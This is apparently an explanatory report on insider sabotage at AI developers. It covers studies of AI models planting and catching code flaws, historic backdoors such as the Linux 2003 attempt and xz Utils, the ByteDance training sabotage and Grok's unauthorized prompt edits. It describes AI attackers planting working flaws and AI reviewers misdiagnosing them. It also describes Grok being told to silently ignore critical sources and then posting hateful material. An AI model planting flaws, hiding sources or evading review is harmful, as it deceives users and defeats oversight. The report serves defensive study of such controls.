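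The *CyberDual* results can also be used to check the independence assumption, because all three AI reviewers saw the same attacks. If their misses had been independent, their overall miss rates imply that about 1.6 of the 1,088 attacks would have got past all three, but 28 did. Some groups of attacks were harder for every reviewer, but calculating the expected number separately for each group still gives a total of fewer than four. Using three AI reviewers is better than using one, but by much less than the formula predicts.

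A reviewer model from another company can catch most of the attacks that a developer's own model misses. GPT-6-Sol caught 91% of all attacks and 69% of those that Sonnet 5 missed. Sonnet 5 alone missed 14% of attacks, and using both models would leave about 4% undetected. If their misses were independent, that figure would be 1.3%. On one group of attacks, the two Claude models missed mostly the same ones, which is a reason for a developer not to rely only on its own models to review its code.

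Yang and colleagues found that Sonnet 5 had written no test input of its own in 60% of the reviews where it missed the flaw, against 27% of those where it caught it. Running the project's existing tests did not help, and a clean result may have reassured the reviewer. These are correlations, and a reviewer that already suspects a piece of code is more likely to write a test for it. Still, a company could reasonably require its AI reviewers to read every changed line and test the changed code with new inputs of their own.

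Rejecting a bad change is not enough if the reviewer misidentifies the flaw. When GPT-6-Sol failed, it usually rejected the change and then edited the wrong code, so the exploit still worked. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) therefore scores AI reviewers separately on whether they block a malicious change and whether they correctly explain why. A wrong explanation could matter even more when the change comes from a malicious human, who could fix the harmless problem named in the review and resubmit the change with the planted flaw intact.

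### False alarms

Neither *CyberDual* nor *PRWeaver* measured how often the reviewers objected to harmless changes. Other research suggests that such false alarms can be a serious problem, though much of it used weaker models. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gave five models short programs with descriptions of what the programs should do. The models often rejected correct code, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found many false positives from small open models that scanned whole projects for vulnerabilities.

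Agreement among many AI reviewers does not guarantee that a flaw is real, either. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some instructed to argue the opposite case, unanimously agreed on a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that a single practical test showed did not exist. The paper also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, ended their rewards program for vulnerability reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

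Even a modest false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones when malicious changes are rare. Suppose a company makes 10,000 code changes a month, one of which contains a planted flaw, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of planted flaws but wrongly flags 2% of honest changes. The reviewer would raise about 200 false alarms a month and at most one real one. Engineers would soon get used to dismissing its warnings, and an insider could dismiss the real one without standing out. The company can limit this risk by having someone other than the change's author decide whether to dismiss a security warning.

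People who see an AI review may also search less of the code themselves. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) compared 72 reviews by 29 developers, some of whom started from comments written by GPT-4. The researchers had planted quality problems in the code, such as logic errors and duplication. GPT-4 had identified 42% of them on average, yet the developers who started from its comments ended with a median of 50%, the same as those who worked alone. The developers with the GPT-4 review focused mostly on the lines it had flagged, and commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those who worked alone.

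Newer models would write better comments, but engineers might still start their reviews from those comments. An engineer who reads the change before opening the AI's comments is more likely to notice something the AI missed. If the engineer reads the comments first, the two reviews are no longer independent, and the formula for n reviewers overstates what the human adds.

### Planted flaws in Linux and xz Utils

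Documented attempts to plant flaws in real software are rare, and the best-known ones come from open-source projects, where outsiders can read the code and the discussion. Two of these attempts were first discovered by some means other than a reviewer reading the change.

In 2003 someone tried to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel's developers kept the main copy of the code in a version control system called BitKeeper and a second copy in another, CVS, for people who disliked BitKeeper. On November 5, Larry McVoy, who founded the company behind BitKeeper, noticed a change in the CVS copy that had no link to a record of approval, according to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013). The change was not in the main copy. Someone had apparently broken into the CVS server and inserted it, and the log falsely named the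 kernel developer David Miller as its author, as Linux Today's *Linux Kernel ‘Back Door’ Attempt* reported.

The change was two lines long and looked like a harmless error check. But one line had a single equals sign where a comparison needs two, so the code would have given the user full control of the system ("root" access) instead of checking whether they already had it. InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) notes that this could pass for a common typing error, except that the function had no reason to deal with the user's identity. McVoy (2003) replied "Good eyes, I missed that" when another developer on the kernel mailing list suggested that it was a backdoor.

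An automatic record exposed the change, and people reading the code then worked out what it did. Dilger (2003), another developer in the discussion, thanked McVoy for the "paranoia" that had led him to add extra checks when exporting the code. The backdoor never appeared in a release, according to Debian's *CVE-2003-1161*. Review can protect a system only if the system rejects unreviewed changes. This attacker avoided review altogether, as an insider with direct access to a server could also do, and xAI said that a 2025 change to Grok's prompt had also circumvented its review process.

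In 2021, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota described sending the Linux kernel's maintainers changes that appeared to fix one problem but introduced a vulnerability, which they called "hypocrite commits". Wang and colleagues cite their paper as evidence that a vulnerability can pass for a helpful contribution. There were far too few changes to give a detection rate. A leading security conference accepted the paper, but Wu and Lu later withdrew it.

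The maintainers had not agreed to take part, and many objected that the researchers had experimented on volunteers and wasted their time. The kernel community stopped accepting contributions from the university and audited its earlier ones, most of which had nothing to do with the experiment. An AI developer that caught an insider planting a flaw would need a similar audit, because every earlier change by that person would become suspect. A company can also test its own reviewers with planted flaws. It can do this more fairly by telling staff that such tests take place and making sure no test flaw reaches users.

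The xz Utils backdoor of 2024 is the closest of these cases to an insider attack. xz Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in October 2021, 29 months before the backdoor became public. Tan gradually won the trust of the project's developers. The Intercept (2024) reports that Tan became co-maintainer alongside the founder, Lasse Collin, and could then add code without anyone's approval, so the number of reviewers in the formula was zero.

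Andres Freund, a software engineer who says he is not a security researcher, found the xz backdoor by accident. He wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that he had noticed remote logins using too much processing power on a test version of Debian Linux, and errors from a memory-checking tool. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the compromised library, compared with 0.3 seconds before. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to xz itself. Most Linux distributions had not yet adopted the affected versions outside pre-release editions.

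A more careful review of the repository might not have exposed the whole attack. Part of the backdoor was only in the packaged release, not in the code that reviewers could read. A company can close that gap by building its releases automatically from the reviewed code and checking that the two match. Most of the rest of the backdoor was in files that looked like test data. Freund had reason to investigate only because the backdoor was slow and caused memory errors.

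### Why machine-learning code is harder to review

Much of the code at an AI developer is ordinary software, such as programs that load files or manage user accounts, and reviewers can treat it as such. Code that controls training is harder to judge because it contains many numbers with no obviously correct value. Some set how strongly each batch of data changes the weights, how often a given dataset appears, or how much each reward signal counts. Researchers change these numbers constantly because finding better ones is part of their job.

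A code change might lower the weight of one reward signal from 0.3 to 0.2. The reviewer can see the change but cannot tell from the code whether it will help, do nothing or make the model worse in a way that suits the author. The author could say it worked better in experiments, which would be a normal explanation. If the author is also the company's leading expert on that signal, the reviewer would have little basis for disagreeing.

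Wang and colleagues describe a similar failure in ordinary web software. Two changes to a login feature together allowed a stolen browser cookie to keep working after the user had reset the password. The AI reviewer described both changes accurately but took them for deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience, and reported no security problem. A malicious author probably has more such excuses in training code, because more of the changes to it really are matters of judgment.

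Testing is also less conclusive. Yang and colleagues could run an exploit and see whether the program crashed. Testing a change in a reward weight requires training one model with the change and another without it, then comparing them. Results can differ between runs by chance alone. Repeating a full training run would usually cost too much, and a cheaper run on a small model may not show an effect that appears only in a large one.

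A useful review of such a change would therefore examine the evidence for it as well as the code. The author could state in advance what the change should improve, and a colleague could repeat a small comparison without using the author's files. This would expose an invented result and make crude sabotage harder. It would help less against a change that brings the promised improvement but also has a hidden effect, because the colleague would measure only the improvement.

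### When AI writes most of the code

When AI writes most of a company's code, engineers produce more changes than their colleagues can read closely, so the company has to accept quicker human reviews or leave more of the reviewing to AI. The extra code also brings accidental flaws that can help hide a planted one. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that an automatic scanner flagged 104 of 675 security-related AI-written changes (15.4%) for introducing at least one possible vulnerability. The most common type was an inefficient text-matching pattern that an attacker could use to slow a program down. The scanner can miss real vulnerabilities and flag harmless code, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

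Labelling code as AI-written may do little to make reviewers more careful. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers tracked the eye movements of people reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as written by an AI tool. Participants spent more time on the labelled code but did not examine it more closely.

AI authorship also makes intent harder to establish. An insider can ask a coding agent for a flawed change and later blame the agent, and the version history may show only that the agent wrote it. A company can preserve more evidence by storing the instructions the agent received and recording which employee gave them. It should also count that employee as the author under the two-person rule. Otherwise, an engineer could have an agent write a change and then approve it as the second person.

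Planting a flaw also takes less skill than it used to. In *CyberDual*, AI attackers produced a working flaw in about three-quarters of their attempts. Sonnet 5 refused 22% of the time but still succeeded about as often overall as GPT-6-Sol, which hardly ever refused. An insider who could not write a subtle exploit alone might now manage it with a model's help.

An AI reviewer also has its own instructions, which someone in the company can edit. One small change, such as telling the reviewer to ignore a certain directory or replacing it with a weaker model, could affect thousands of later reviews. A human needs to approve any such change, since the reviewer can't be relied on to check a change that weakens it.

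## The sabotage of model training at ByteDance in 2024

In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, a graduate student at Peking University who had interned on its commercial technology team for three years. The company accused him of interfering with the team's AI model training. Tian has since admitted to stopping another intern's training jobs, but he denies most of the other accusations. If his former colleagues are right, much of the tampering took place directly on the training machines, where a code reviewer would not have seen it.

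### From the dismissal to the appeal

ByteDance dates the interference to June and July 2024, but it said nothing in public until rumors spread that October. On October 18, messages on the Chinese platform WeChat claimed that an intern had planted destructive code in a large technology company's model training. According to Wu, a reporter for TechNode, the messages claimed that more than 8,000 GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing in AI training) were affected and that losses were in the tens of millions of dollars. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, found other anonymous posts that put the damage at up to $10 million, and the article's headline presented that figure as fact.

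On October 19, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with training for a research project, but called the claims about GPUs and losses "seriously exaggerated", without giving figures of its own. According to Futurism, the company said the interference "did not affect the formal commercial projects and online business" or its large models.

On November 5, ByteDance sent its staff a disciplinary notice. According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), the notice said that a former intern surnamed Tian, unhappy with how the team shared its resources, had written and altered code to attack the team's training jobs. The company also informed his university and two anti-fraud business associations.

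A court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted ByteDance's lawsuit on November 25. Wang and Jin reported in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that the company wanted 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in costs and a public apology. Mo and Goh of Reuters noted that a claim of this size against an intern was unusual in China. The press took its details of the alleged tampering from the November 5 notice, so the notice and the lawsuit coverage count as one source.

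On December 4 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave a best paper award to a paper on VAR, a method for generating images. Tian was the first of its five authors, and the paper came from Peking University and his old department, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024). An open letter, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, accused him of breaking into company GPUs to advance the work. Tian calls that a rumor. The conference told his critics that it judges papers only on their scientific value, according to 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026).

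The court has since ruled partly for ByteDance. Bloomberg reviewed the ruling and reported that the court found a breach of contract, ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and stripped him of his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the court rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so the lost wages may be part of that sum rather than a further penalty. ByteDance's appeal was still open in mid-October 2026.

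The court has not published its judgment, so outsiders cannot tell which acts it considered proven. It could have found a breach of contract based on what Tian admits alone. The award, about 6% of what ByteDance asked for, is also weak evidence of the true loss. TechNode cited lawyers who thought the original demand matched direct losses such as wasted computing power, but ByteDance has not published a calculation.

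### Three accounts of the interference

Tian gave his fullest account on a podcast on October 12, 2026, days after news broke that his new AI company had raised nearly $30 million. Within 13 hours, a long written statement appeared online that contradicted him and named five former colleagues as witnesses. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) compared both versions with ByteDance's notices.

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
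|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June and July 2024 | About five times in roughly ten days | March to July 2024 |
| Target | The team's research training | One other intern's jobs | Two projects: LlamaGen (images) and Goku (video) |
| Method | Writing and altering code | A program, written with ChatGPT's help, that froze or stopped jobs | Altered software on the shared machines and altered model weights |
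| Motive | Anger over the division of resources | Stopping an intern who took other people's GPUs | A shortage of GPUs for his own project |

The colleagues' statement is the most detailed of the three, and its witnesses were close to the events. 凤凰网科技 checked the online profiles of three of the witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on the Goku paper. But the colleagues say that Tian ruined months of their work, and their statement warns investors about him, so they are hardly neutral. Neither ByteDance nor a court has confirmed the parts of the statement that go beyond the company's notice.

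Tian's story seems to have changed. Company insiders said in 2024 that he repeatedly denied the interference, blamed another intern and reported the accusations to the police as defamation. In 2026 he said that he had never denied his actions or blamed anyone else, and that he had apologized to colleagues in a large video meeting in July 2024. He said he had gone to the police only to find out who was writing about him online. The evidence for the earlier denials is imperfect because it consists of remarks by unnamed insiders and a screenshot that circulated on WeChat.

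His admission still shows that an intern could halt a colleague's training jobs without permission. According to Tian, the other intern had been doing the same thing openly, using administrator rights, and the team's leader had failed to stop it. He used this to justify what he called "fighting fire with fire". His stated motive is therefore fairly close to the one ByteDance gave, because both concern who got the GPUs.

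Nobody has shown that the interference changed a model in public use. Wu notes that it affected the team's own training jobs, not Doubao, ByteDance's publicly available chatbot. The case is therefore evidence about sabotage, but only weak evidence about whether an insider could make a released model serve his own ends. Someone attempting that would want training to run smoothly, so colleagues would have no crashes to investigate.

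### Why the faults looked like ordinary failures

A large training job splits its work among many GPUs that must keep exchanging results, so one faulty machine can stop the whole job or send bad numbers to the rest. Such faults are common even without sabotage. 虎嗅网 cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

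At the same failure rate per GPU, a job on 1,000 GPUs would stop about once every two days. The colleagues say Goku's training stopped every day or two at first. Its exact GPU count is not public, but it began with about as many as Tian's project, which had more than a thousand. So the first interruptions may have looked normal.

Later, by their account, Goku could hardly run for two or three hours at a time. On 1,000 GPUs, that would be about 20 times Meta's rate of interruptions per GPU, and on 4,000 about five times. The model's prediction error also kept jumping, which made the experiments useless. The team recognized that something was badly wrong. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the jobs around the clock and met every morning and evening to hand over the search for the cause. But they were looking for a technical fault, which could have been in the hardware,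 the data, the settings or the training code.

Intermittent faults also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If a fault spoils 30% of runs, 70% will still succeed after a useless repair. The chance that every run succeeds despite the fault falls below 5% only after nine runs, and few teams on a busy cluster would wait that long.

The colleagues also allege that Tian joined the group chat and meetings about the failures, heard which causes people suspected, and changed his code in response. Anonymous posts in October 2024 and the open letter to NeurIPS had made a similar claim, though all of these accounts may come from the same people. In the podcast, Tian did not explain what he was doing while his colleagues searched for the cause. If the allegation is true, the team's openness helped him avoid detection. A company that suspects sabotage can have a small group investigate separately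 and exclude anyone with access to the affected machines.

There may have been an earlier chance to discover the problem. According to the statement, LlamaGen trained badly in March because Tian had altered a copy of T5, a publicly available model it used to process text. LlamaGen's author downloaded a fresh copy, and the trouble stopped. Nobody investigated why, although comparing the two files would have shown that they differed.

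The statement describes the discovery as partly luck. On July 30 a team member investigating a failure noticed strange code in the software on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. Asked why he had used it, Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter because it had no direct evidence. The next day another colleague found a set of scripts in Tian's personal folder that seemed designed to disrupt training. The team compared them with the failures of the previous months, and ByteDance's security staff then questioned him.

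### How loading a checkpoint can run code

Researchers constantly share checkpoints, and some checkpoint formats can hold commands that run when the file is loaded, though many researchers think of these files as only numbers. Pickle, a common way of saving objects in Python, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and the computer follows them when someone loads the file. If the instructions include a harmful command, the computer runs it with that person's permissions. The model may then work normally, giving the person no reason to suspect anything.

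In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) examined 15 model formats. They rated pickle and four close relatives as vulnerable to this kind of attack, and four formats associated with the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and Keras as partly vulnerable. They knew of no way to insert code in the other six, which include safetensors, a format that loads only numerical data.

The researchers also built a scanner and ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. It found 91 malicious models among some 705,000, or about one in 7,700. They warned that earlier scanners mostly look for the names of suspicious functions and do not analyze what the code does, so they can miss disguised attacks and flag harmless files. Employees probably have even less reason to scan a checkpoint from a colleague than one that a stranger uploaded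 to a public site.

The link between this weakness and ByteDance remains unconfirmed. According to Wu, the Chinese outlet Jiemian reported in October 2024 that the intern had exploited a Hugging Face vulnerability to insert code into shared models. The 2026 statement differs slightly, alleging that a checkpoint carried a backdoor into the machines (not hidden behavior in a model) so that later interference could start automatically. ByteDance's public statement and its notice mention neither mechanism, and Tian denies using a virus or hacking of any kind.

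### Controls that would have helped

Permissions that let people stop or change only their own project's jobs would have helped whichever account of the case is true. They would have blocked the conduct Tian admits to and, if he is right about the other intern, the conduct that provoked him. They would also have kept him out of Goku's software unless he worked on that project. Such limits would make work somewhat less convenient, because researchers who share machines often fix each other's problems. The staff who maintain the cluster would still need broad access.

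Safe file formats would have prevented only the alleged backdoor in the checkpoint. A safetensors file can still contain wrong values, and it offers no protection if someone alters the training software. A company can protect the software by starting every job from a fresh copy and comparing that copy's checksum with that of an approved version. Checking file dates would not be enough, because the colleagues say the altered files kept their original dates.

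A signed checkpoint combines a checksum with proof of who approved the file, so it would expose tampering with a colleague's finished weights. It would not necessarily have helped LlamaGen, because 虎嗅网 reports that the project relied on T5 output that Tian supplied, and he could have signed an altered file. Comparing the file with the public original would have been a better check.

Signatures are more useful if they also record which training run produced a model. The colleagues accuse Tian of deploying PixArt, an openly available image model, in an internal test service and presenting it as his team's own work. The engineers who installed it received a sealed package and could not see its contents. Neither ByteDance nor a court has confirmed this accusation. If the company had required a signed record of the training run, a substitute model would have lacked one.

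Once somebody knew which machine to look at, the login records led to Tian within a day. Like Twitter's logs in 2020, they didn't help until someone investigated. The investigation could have started much earlier if ByteDance had logged who changed the shared software and set up an automatic alert for changes outside the normal process. ByteDance would have needed to keep that log on a separate system, because otherwise anyone with administrator rights on the training machines might have been able to edit it.

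## The Grok prompt changes of 2025

ByteDance accused a particular person and took him to court, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has revealed much less about who changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok in 2025. It acknowledged one unauthorized edit to Grok's system prompt in February and another in May. In July, a code update that xAI did not call unauthorized restored old instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic material for much of a day.

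xAI has since changed its name twice. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it on February 2, 2026, and it became SpaceXAI that July, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo*. In October Musk announced a further change to match President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence", as Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reported. The company now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, for instance in SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026).

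### February: an instruction to ignore critical sources

xAI released a new model, Grok 3, in mid-February 2025. Within days, users were sharing replies in which it said that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder who led xAI's engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure", according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. As a quick fix, xAI added a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on death penalty cases. Grok was also naming Musk as a leading source of misinformation on X, the social network he owns.

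On February 23 an X user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted a screenshot of another line in the prompt, which instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to the post, which Latin Times (2025) reproduced, the line was in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. Grok could search the web before answering, so someone who asked about misinformation would have received an answer based on the remaining sources, with no sign that any had been excluded.

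People discovered the line because Grok would reveal its instructions to users who asked. Al-Sibai's *Get Grokked* describes a user who asked who spread the most disinformation on X and demanded to see the instructions behind the answer. The line did not work reliably. Walls still got Grok to criticize both men, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*.

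Nobody outside xAI knows exactly when the line was added. Grok 3 had been public for less than a week, so the line could have affected that model's users for only a few days. Babuschkin said xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out.

He said an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. In another post he added that this person had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that Musk was not involved, and that "the system is working as it should" because xAI kept its prompts open to users. He did not promise a new check on prompt edits in any of his reported posts.

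Part of this explanation is believable, since xAI had just added one line to stop embarrassing answers about Musk and Trump, and an employee could easily have seen a second line as the same kind of fix. But accounts differ on how the change got through. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported that a review had missed it before a larger update went live. If so, the employee had submitted the change for review, and the reviewer was partly at fault. If the employee asked nobody, xAI either did not require review or did not enforce the requirement. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change Grok's prompt without review. Another X user replied that of course they could not, and that Babuschkin was doing damage control.

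The claim about openness was also doubtful. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin answered that the instruction was only meant to stop Grok from accidentally including the prompt in its replies.

### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers users on X. For several hours, the account brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The phrase refers to the claim that white people there are victims of a genocide, which the South African government strongly denies. Grok raised the subject when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). It did the same when asked how often the streaming service HBO had changed its name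 and when asked about a wrestling match.

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok with a photo from a dog show and the question "is this true?" The reply discussed attacks on white farmers. She told Newsday (2025) that a chatbot's answers normally vary, but Grok's kept making nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had written the response into Grok's instructions and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended.

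This kind of mistake is easy to make because the system prompt accompanies every question, so an instruction about one subject can affect answers about any other. If Golbeck is right, a better-worded edit would have affected only answers about South Africa and could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

xAI has not published the line. Grok's replies are no substitute, because they contradicted each other. When CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote the claim, Grok denied it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In another reply it described an instruction to accept the claim as real and to raise it "even if the query is unrelated". *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes that reply but warns that chatbots often invent such details. In February, Babuschkin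 had confirmed the line that Grok revealed. Nobody at xAI has done so for the May version.

X users noticed the problem first. The replies stopped within hours and many soon disappeared from X, but xAI told reporters nothing for more than a day. Late on Thursday, nearly two days after the edit, it posted an explanation, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. xAI called the edit "an unauthorized modification" that directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", and said it violated the company's policies and values. It also admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

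This time xAI promised remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and let the public comment on every change. It would also add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. Of these measures, only the monitoring could limit the harm from an edit that had already got through, whoever made it.

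*Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that Grok later cast doubt on the accepted figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and that xAI blamed the same edit. That explanation is hard to reconcile with xAI's description of the edit as calling for a specific response on one political topic. The edit may have been broader than xAI described, or the reply may have had another cause. Publishing the text of the edit would help show which.

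### July: old instructions return

In early July xAI deliberately changed Grok's political instructions. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it stated that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. On July 4 he said that Grok had improved significantly. That weekend xAI added instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims. Users soon complained that Grok had shifted to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

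In a separate change at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday, July 7, xAI updated code upstream of Grok's account on X, and the update unexpectedly restored instructions that the company had stopped using. By Tuesday Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" and praising Hitler. In one thread it made antisemitic remarks about the surname Steinberg. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

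The update was live for 16 hours, so xAI must have disabled the account at around 3 PM on Tuesday. The company said it noticed the posts that morning and immediately began investigating. If that means before noon Pacific time, Grok went on posting for at least three hours after xAI knew of the problem. Far-right users had also noticed the posts, and some were encouraging Grok. The incident came less than two months after xAI promised 24-hour monitoring. In the reported parts of its July explanation, xAI did not say whether the monitoring team was working by then or what it did that night.

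Musk said on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI gave a fuller explanation late that Friday, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. Staff had looked for the cause by running ablations, tests that remove or alter one part of a system at a time to see whether the behavior stops. They blamed three of the old lines. One said that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another instructed it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines caused Grok to go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

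This is a good explanation for replies that echoed other users, but a less complete one for the Nazi references that, as Engadget noted, sometimes appeared without anyone asking for them. The line about offending people may account for some of those, and the model's training may too. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such models start from unfiltered online text and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic parts.

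The "politically incorrect" instruction from the weekend may also have contributed. xAI removed it on Tuesday, during the same emergency, which makes it harder for outsiders to separate the causes. But xAI restored it on July 15, so the company presumably did not consider it the main cause. Outsiders also could not have checked the old lines in advance, because Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that at least one of them had never appeared in xAI's published prompts.

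xAI apologized, deleted the old code and said it had restructured the whole system to prevent a repeat. It also said it would publish the new prompt.

### Tampering and failed change control

xAI never suggested that the July update lacked approval or that anyone had wanted the result. On its account, this was a failure of change control, not tampering. An engineer made an update for some other purpose, and whoever approved it, if anyone did, apparently failed to realize that it would reactivate old instructions. In February and May, as xAI described them, someone put a political instruction into the prompt on purpose and without the approval the company expected. The February edit was probably well meant, but it was still unauthorized.

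Users could not have made this distinction from Grok's posts, because in both May and July the chatbot suddenly began to produce extreme political material. The July episode was arguably worse, although nobody appears to have intended it, so the severity of the result is poor evidence of sabotage.

A two-person rule for prompt edits would have stopped the February and May changes if xAI had enforced it. It might well have failed to stop the July change, because that update altered code that decided which instructions reached the model, and a reviewer may have seen no new prompt text. Comparing the complete prompt before and after the update would have been more likely to expose the old instructions.

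### What xAI disclosed

| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the change | Confirmed after users had posted it | Withheld | The three lines it blamed |
| Time of the change | Not given | About 3:15 AM | About 11 PM |
| Duration | Not given | Not given | 16 hours |
| Who made it | An unnamed former OpenAI employee | Not stated | Not stated |
| Motive | Thought it would help | Not stated | None; the effect was unintended |
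| Route to users | Made without asking anyone | Review "circumvented", no details | An update to upstream code |
| Internal logs | Not published | Not published | Not published |

xAI was most open about the July incident, in which it accused nobody. In May, when it alleged a breach of its own rules, it withheld almost everything that would let outsiders test the allegation. Some of this secrecy was reasonable. A company has good grounds not to expose an employee to public anger, and it may need to hide the route around review until it has closed it. Neither reason applies to the text of the edit. xAI had already reversed it, and the company started publishing its other prompts on the same day.

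Engadget noted that xAI also did not reveal whether it had disciplined anyone. The company had revealed more in February, when Babuschkin disclosed the employee's previous employer but not their name. Colleagues could probably have identified the person from that. An OpenAI engineer accused xAI's management of publicly scapegoating an employee.

### How well the rogue-employee explanation holds up

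Many news reports attributed the May edit to a "rogue employee", as in WSVN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions*. xAI itself wrote that "an unauthorized modification was made" but did not say who made it. It mentioned employees only when it promised to stop them from changing the prompt without review. The most natural reading is that an employee made the edit, but xAI's wording would also fit a contractor, an executive or an intruder with a stolen login. An intruder seems the least likely, because xAI would have had good reason to say that an outsider was to blame.

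Critics suspected Musk or people close to him. Musk was born in South Africa and had often made the claim Grok was now raising. The edit came the same week the Trump administration brought a small group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that, since soon after Grok's launch, people had asked whether Musk or his lieutenants were interfering with its answers. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* called it "a real mystery who tinkered with Grok" and said xAI's explanation raised more questions than it answered.

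This evidence is circumstantial and weaker than it may seem. The subject of the edit suggests that whoever made it shared Musk's views or wanted to please him, which could describe Musk or any number of his employees. The time of the edit, 3:15 in the morning, doesn't help much either, because it fits an engineer working late or in another time zone as well as someone avoiding colleagues.

The edit was crude, which is slight evidence that it was not ordered through normal channels. xAI's leaders could change Grok's politics openly, as they did in July, so they had no need to evade their own review process. But a powerful person may skip review simply because it is slow. In February, Babuschkin expressly denied that Musk was involved. xAI's statement in May contained no such denial, but the omission is only weak evidence that he was involved.

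The word "unauthorized" also does not exclude an executive. xAI has not published the rules it had for prompt changes at the time. If those rules required review for everyone, an edit by Musk would have been unauthorized. If they exempted senior staff, an employee who made the edit on an executive's instructions might have broken no rule. Twitter likewise never disclosed which rules applied to the contractor who deactivated Trump's account in 2017.

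Babuschkin had called the February instruction "obviously not in line with our values", but later events cast some doubt on that claim. Seven weeks later, on April 13, The Decoder reported that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump when asked who spread the most misinformation on X. Instead, it answered that the question was hard to settle, and it questioned the definition of misinformation in terms that resembled Musk's. This was roughly the result that the unnamed employee had reportedly sought without permission.

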